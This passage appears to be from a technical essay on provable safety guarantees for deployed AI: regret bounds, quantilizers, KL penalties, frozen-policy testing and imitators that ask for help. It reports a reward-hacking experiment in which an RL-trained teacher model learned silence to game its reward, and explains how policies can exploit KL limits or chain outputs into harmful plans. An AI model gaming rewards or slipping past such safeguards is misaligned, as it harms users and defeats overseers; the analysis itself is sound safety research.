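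Christiano avoids this mistake in his low-stakes argument by including a decision's long-run consequences in its utility U_t. But one decision can then lower U_t by about T, so ρ is also about T, and a target of order ρk√T is vacuous from the start.

### Why sublinear regret can still be a disaster

Over 100 million rounds, a regret bound of √T caps total regret at 10,000, an average of 0.0001 per round. Because the bound limits only the total, that regret could be spread evenly across all the replies or concentrated in 10,000 replies that each do the maximum possible harm.

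If harm means an irreparable disaster, the average is even less reassuring. With a 0.0001 chance of disaster in every round, the probability of getting through 100 million rounds safely is about e^(−10,000). For a disaster to be unlikely over a whole deployment, the chances in each round must add up to well below 1, however long it lasts.

Dai raised a related objection in his exchange with Christiano about iterated amplification. A regret bound covers the whole period since training began, so a learner that has made few mistakes has some of its permitted regret left over. Dai first thought that developers might use up this remaining regret during training, after which the model could add only about 1/√T of regret per step, even if its inputs changed. Christiano called this "extremely infeasible", because developers would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could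 make.

Dai then asked what use the bound was. If the regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, the model could answer the next 1,000 questions wrongly without violating it. Christiano agreed, but replied that he needed only a guarantee of good average performance, and that running a task 1,001 times would be enough to guarantee one good result. This would probably still be a tiny fraction of the total training time.

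His reply makes sense for the task he had in mind, testing another model's robustness. If the tester fails 10 per cent of the time, the developers lose 10 per cent of their tests, but the tested model does not become unsafe on 10 per cent of its inputs. Nobody acts on the results until the tests are complete, so earlier mistakes do little harm. At a help desk, however, each of the 1,000 wrong answers goes to a customer.

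Dai also worried that the system might incur the remaining regret after deployment, when human feedback could be far too slow to correct a fast AI. Christiano agreed and said this was true of any machine-learning system. He thought that if iterated amplification worked at all, it was more likely than not that human involvement could shrink to answering small questions or disappear. That would make corrections faster, but he had also acknowledged that corrective data generally comes too late when a failure is catastrophic.

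A guarantee for high-stakes use therefore has to limit the harm of each output before anyone sees its consequences. Several known bounds do this. They don't require the learner to search for the best text, so the number of possible texts doesn't make them vacuous the way it does a K-armed bound.

### Staying close to a safe distribution

Suppose that a policy π never gives a completion more than C times its probability under the base model π₀. If harm is never negative, then for every prompt x

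Σ π(y|x)h(y) ≤ C × Σ π₀(y|x)h(y),

where both sums run over all completions. The policy's expected harm is thus at most C times the base model's. C is a coverage coefficient, and smoothed regret puts the same kind of cap on the comparator, but here the cap applies to the learner itself.

If the base model's expected harm is 10^(−6) per completion and C is 100, the policy's expected harm is at most 10^(−4). Over a million rounds, that is at most 100 units of harm, compared with 1 for the base model. Over 100 million rounds it is at most 10,000, the same as a regret bound of √T. The density-ratio bound grows in proportion to T, so it is smaller than √T for shorter deployments and larger for longer ones.

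Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a decision rule with this property, called a quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each action. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected cost of at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. In general, C is 1/q.

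Drawing 100 completions from the base model and returning the one that a reward model scores highest gives the same cap. The probability of returning a given completion is at most the probability that it appears among the 100, which is at most 100 times its base-model probability. This holds however bad the reward model is. If it gives its highest score to a worthless completion that the base model writes once in a million samples, users see that completion at most once in 10,000 responses on average.

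*When to use quantilization* explains that the cap matters because all the hidden harm might come from an action that the policy makes much more probable than the base distribution does. A pure maximiser always chooses a single action, and so do many agents that maximise a mixture of reward and closeness to human behaviour. Among policies that satisfy a given cap, a quantilizer also has the highest expected utility.

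But the guarantee also makes the policy less useful, because the cap limits excellent texts as strictly as harmful ones. If the base model writes a brilliant answer once in a billion samples, a policy with C = 100 writes it at most once in ten million. Reducing q may not be worthwhile either. If the base distribution's average hidden harm is 0.001, reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the largest possible hidden harm from 0.01 to 0.1. The visible reward would have to rise by at least 0.09 to make up for this.

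The bound also requires overseers to count harm separately from hidden benefits. Suppose that one base-model reply in 1,000 exposes a fraud and saves a customer £1,000, while another one in 1,000 leaks data and costs a customer £1,000. The average hidden effect is zero, but a quantilizer might discard all the replies of the first kind and make the second kind 100 times as common, at an average cost of £100 per reply. *When to use quantilization* notes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If they can't be worse than some known amount, ordinary optimisation may do better than quantilization.

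Harm is even harder to bound when decisions repeat. Suppose a harmful plan takes five outputs, and at each step the base model has a 1 per cent chance of producing the next one. The base model then completes the plan with probability 10^(−10). A policy with C = 100 for each output can complete it every time, since the permitted ratio for the whole sequence is 100^5 = 10^10. According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends the idea to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. Its polynomial-time algorithm assumes that costs are independent, which a five-step plan like this one appears to violate.

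The usual KL penalty is a weaker safeguard than a cap on the ratio, because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio over texts. A cap of C = 100 limits that logarithm to at most 4.6 for every text. If only the average has to be at most 4.6, a policy can produce a harmful text about 38 per cent of the time even though the base model produces it once in a million samples. Under the cap, the policy would produce that text at most once in 10,000 samples.

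### Testing a frozen policy

The quantilizer bound requires a base model that is known to be nearly harmless. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes quantilization as appealing because it can make a class of actions safe without requiring trust in each action. But it also raises the question of where "trusted" distributions come from.

One answer is to freeze a model and test it. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated sampling from a base model, but p is now the probability that a completion is harmful. If p is more than about 3/n, the chance that n independent samples are all harmless is below 5 per cent. So if all n samples are harmless, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. Three million harmless samples, for instance, give a bound of one in a million, as in the quantilizer example.

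The calculation doesn't depend on K or on how the developers trained the model. In his exchange with Dai, Christiano similarly suggested freezing an agent once it seems to work and then testing it for much longer. But if even one harmful output is too many, the test has to be longer than the deployment. To show that a deployment of 100 million rounds will produce less than one harmful output on average, the overseer needs about 300 million harmless samples.

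The main drawback is that the policy can no longer learn. Christiano's regret argument depends on continued training, but any retraining produces a new policy with an unknown harm rate, which invalidates the test. A company could avoid this problem by freezing only the base model and continuing to train the reward model that selects among the base model's drafts. If the reward model selects from 100 drafts, the harm rate stays below 100 × 3/n, whatever the reward model learns.

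Like measurements of coverage, the test provides little evidence about prompts from other sources or about a model that can recognise a test. A new product, a new group of users or a deliberate attack can change the harm rate even if the model stays the same. If the graders notice only half of harmful outputs, the bound on the true rate doubles.

### When the base model imitates trusted people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a policy can be close to a base model but far from the people whose writing the base model learned to predict. Suppose that a trusted adviser would never write a certain reply, but the base model hasn't seen enough data to rule it out and writes it once in a million samples. Although the base model is an excellent imitation of the adviser, a policy identical to it has a KL divergence of zero from the base model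 and an infinite divergence from the adviser.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of the people it imitates, with more weight on shorter programs. When an event happens for the first time, some policy can obtain nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator in KL divergence. The permitted divergence is roughly the total length of three programs, which describe the reward function, the event and a number related to the reward level, plus a constant. If all three are simple, even a tight KL limit allows this policy, however safe the imitated people are.

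For each model of the trusted people, the proof constructs a twin that behaves identically until the new event occurs, then switches to maximising reward. The twin's program is Δ bits longer, so its prior weight is smaller by a factor of at most 2^Δ. No data from before the event can distinguish the two, so the imitator must treat the twin as a real possibility, and a learner that maximises reward can exploit this. More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extraordinarily slow.

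A cap of C = 100 on the entire remaining deployment would rule out any switch that requires more than about seven bits. The same cap on each of 1,000 outputs allows a total of about 6,600 bits, which is enough for many programs.

Cohen and colleagues used the language model Mixtral as both the base model and a simulated student. They trained a copy by reinforcement learning to play a teacher, rewarding it when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited its total KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. With the 20-nat limit, another language model judged the trained teacher better than the base model in only 11.3 per cent of comparisons.

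The switch to silence used most of the allowance early in the conversation and little afterwards. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, silence was at least as common. A divergence of 10 nats would suggest that one training conversation in 22,000 contained a teacher who repeatedly ignored a student in this way, but the researchers doubt it was even that common. The experiment supports the idea that learners exploit simple behaviours that an imitator can't rule out. It did not test whether the policies with the highest reward are usually simple, and it produced bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

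### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) had already introduced an imitator that avoids this problem by underestimating probabilities. It keeps a list of plausible models of the demonstrator, the person it imitates. For each possible action, it uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives it. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

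Suppose three plausible models of a help-desk worker give reply A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and give reply B the rest. The imitator sends A with probability 0.5 and B with probability 0.3, and asks the worker with probability 0.2. If even one plausible model gives a reply zero probability, the imitator never sends that reply on its own.

The true demonstrator has to be among the countably many models the imitator starts with. Let w be the prior probability of the true model, and α the threshold for staying on the list of plausible models. If α is less than δw, the true model stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The imitator's probability for any action then never exceeds the demonstrator's, so in this respect it achieves C = 1 relative to a real person.

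When the imitator asks for help, the demonstrator may also choose the same action, so the action's total probability can be at most 1 + θ times its probability under the demonstrator, where θ is the probability of asking. These factors could compound over a long deployment, so showing that a whole run is safe requires a separate theorem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator always in charge, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. The theorem doesn't require the environment to restart after mistakes.

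The paper also proves that the sum of θ³ over all rounds has a finite expectation. By Hölder's inequality, the expected number of questions in T rounds is then at most of order T^(2/3). With a constant of 1, that is about 215,000 questions in 100 million rounds. The constant may be much larger if the true model has a tiny prior probability, because α must be smaller still and more models stay on the list.

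In a toy example, the demonstrator recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations stopped matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million models. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, it asked about 487 questions on average, and no client left. A client wanted a recommendation in only three-eighths of the time steps, so the imitator asked a question in about 4 per cent of those steps.

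An imitator like this can do no better than the demonstrator it copies, so Cohen and colleagues (2024) suggest using it as the base policy for reinforcement learning. Since its probabilities are never higher than the demonstrator's, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is at least as close to the demonstrator. If the divergence is finite, the trained policy never does anything the demonstrator never does.

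They expect this to allow "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best a superhuman system could achieve. The system would also sometimes have to ask for help instead of acting. They also say nobody yet knows how to approximate the imitator efficiently enough for practical use. Until someone does, the guarantee does not apply to any actual language model.

### Asking for help with unfamiliar inputs

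Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the list of models with a measure of similarity between inputs. In each round, the learner sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μ_t(x, y) is the probability that action y avoids catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. The learner never observes these payoffs. Its regret is

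(product of the mentor's payoffs) − (product of the learner's payoffs),

and the aim is for this total to approach zero as T grows.

The learner can use the mentor's advice in new situations only if similar inputs call for similar actions. The paper therefore assumes what it calls local generalization. If the mentor's action is m(x) for input x and m(x′) for input x′, then

|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′),

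for some constant L. In other words, advice about a nearly identical case is nearly as safe as advice about the case itself.

This is not enough without a restriction on the mentor's policy. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the fraction of rounds in which an algorithm asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, which means that in the worst case it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

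The proof divides the inputs, numbers between 0 and 1, into many small sections and chooses the safe action separately for each. With 100 million rounds, a million sections and far fewer than a million questions, the learner gets no advice about most sections and has to guess. With L = 1, a wrong guess carries at most a one in two million chance of catastrophe, but the learner makes so many that its chance of avoiding catastrophe overall is only about four in a million. As in the bandit lower bound, the learner fails because learning about one section gives it no information about the others.

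The positive theorem assumes that the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's. It covers problems with two possible actions, and either of two conditions is enough:

- The class has finite Littlestone dimension d, and the inputs can follow any pattern.
- The class has finite VC dimension d, and no set of inputs ever has more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every combination of the two actions.)

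If inputs have n dimensions and D is the largest distance between any two that the learner meets, then

expected regret is at most of order (dL/σ) × T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T,

expected questions are at most of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) × ((d/σ) log T + D^n).

Under the Littlestone condition, the bound does not depend on σ. The algorithm runs a version of Hedge that updates only when it queries the mentor. It queries at random times and whenever Hedge selects an action that the mentor has not recommended for any sufficiently similar input. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one, so the product of the two limits can approach zero even though the learner continues to make mistakes.

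The 2025 extension by Plaut and colleagues covers irreversible environments in which the learner must also earn reward. Because the learner never observes the payoffs, a single run satisfies the safety bound for every payoff function that meets the similarity condition. Some of these functions measure how likely the learner is to end up in situations the mentor would have avoided. A learner that does well on all of them must stay close to the mentor's path, so it also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret in the catastrophe problem.

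The extension also changes the rates. The table shows both results for 100 million rounds, with every factor except the powers of T set to 1. Both papers prove bounds on regret, which here means the sum of the additional chances of catastrophe.

| Dimensions of the input | Rounds with a question, 2024 | Regret, 2024 | Rounds with a question, 2025 | Regret, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.002 | 1% | 0.01 |
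| 10 | 65% | 0.42 | 43% | 0.43 |
| 100 | 96% | 0.91 | 91% | 0.91 |

This guarantee is useful in one dimension. In 100 dimensions, the mentor makes nearly all the decisions and the regret bound is close to vacuous. Under the 2025 bound, the learner would need 10^44 rounds in 10 dimensions and 10^404 in 100 to bring the question rate down to 1 per cent. The learner no longer has to search through all possible texts, but it has to cover the space of possible inputs with questions, and the size of that space also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

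The bounds also grow with the number of actions. To handle more than two actions, Plaut and colleagues run a separate yes-or-no learner for each action and add up the bounds. If an action is a whole 100-token completion, this multiplies the bounds by 10^470. If an action is a single token, the factor is 50,257 for GPT-2's vocabulary, but there are 100 times as many decisions and the mentor has to help choose individual tokens. Plaut and colleagues expect that better methods could weaken this dependence on the number of actions. They also suggest that starting with a set of examples could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the learner would not have to cover the whole input space by asking.

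The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so it is only as good as the mentor's record. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better to avoid the application. The learner must also measure the distance between inputs perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. No such detector exists for language models. If a dangerous request looks like a familiar one, the learner may answer it without asking the mentor.
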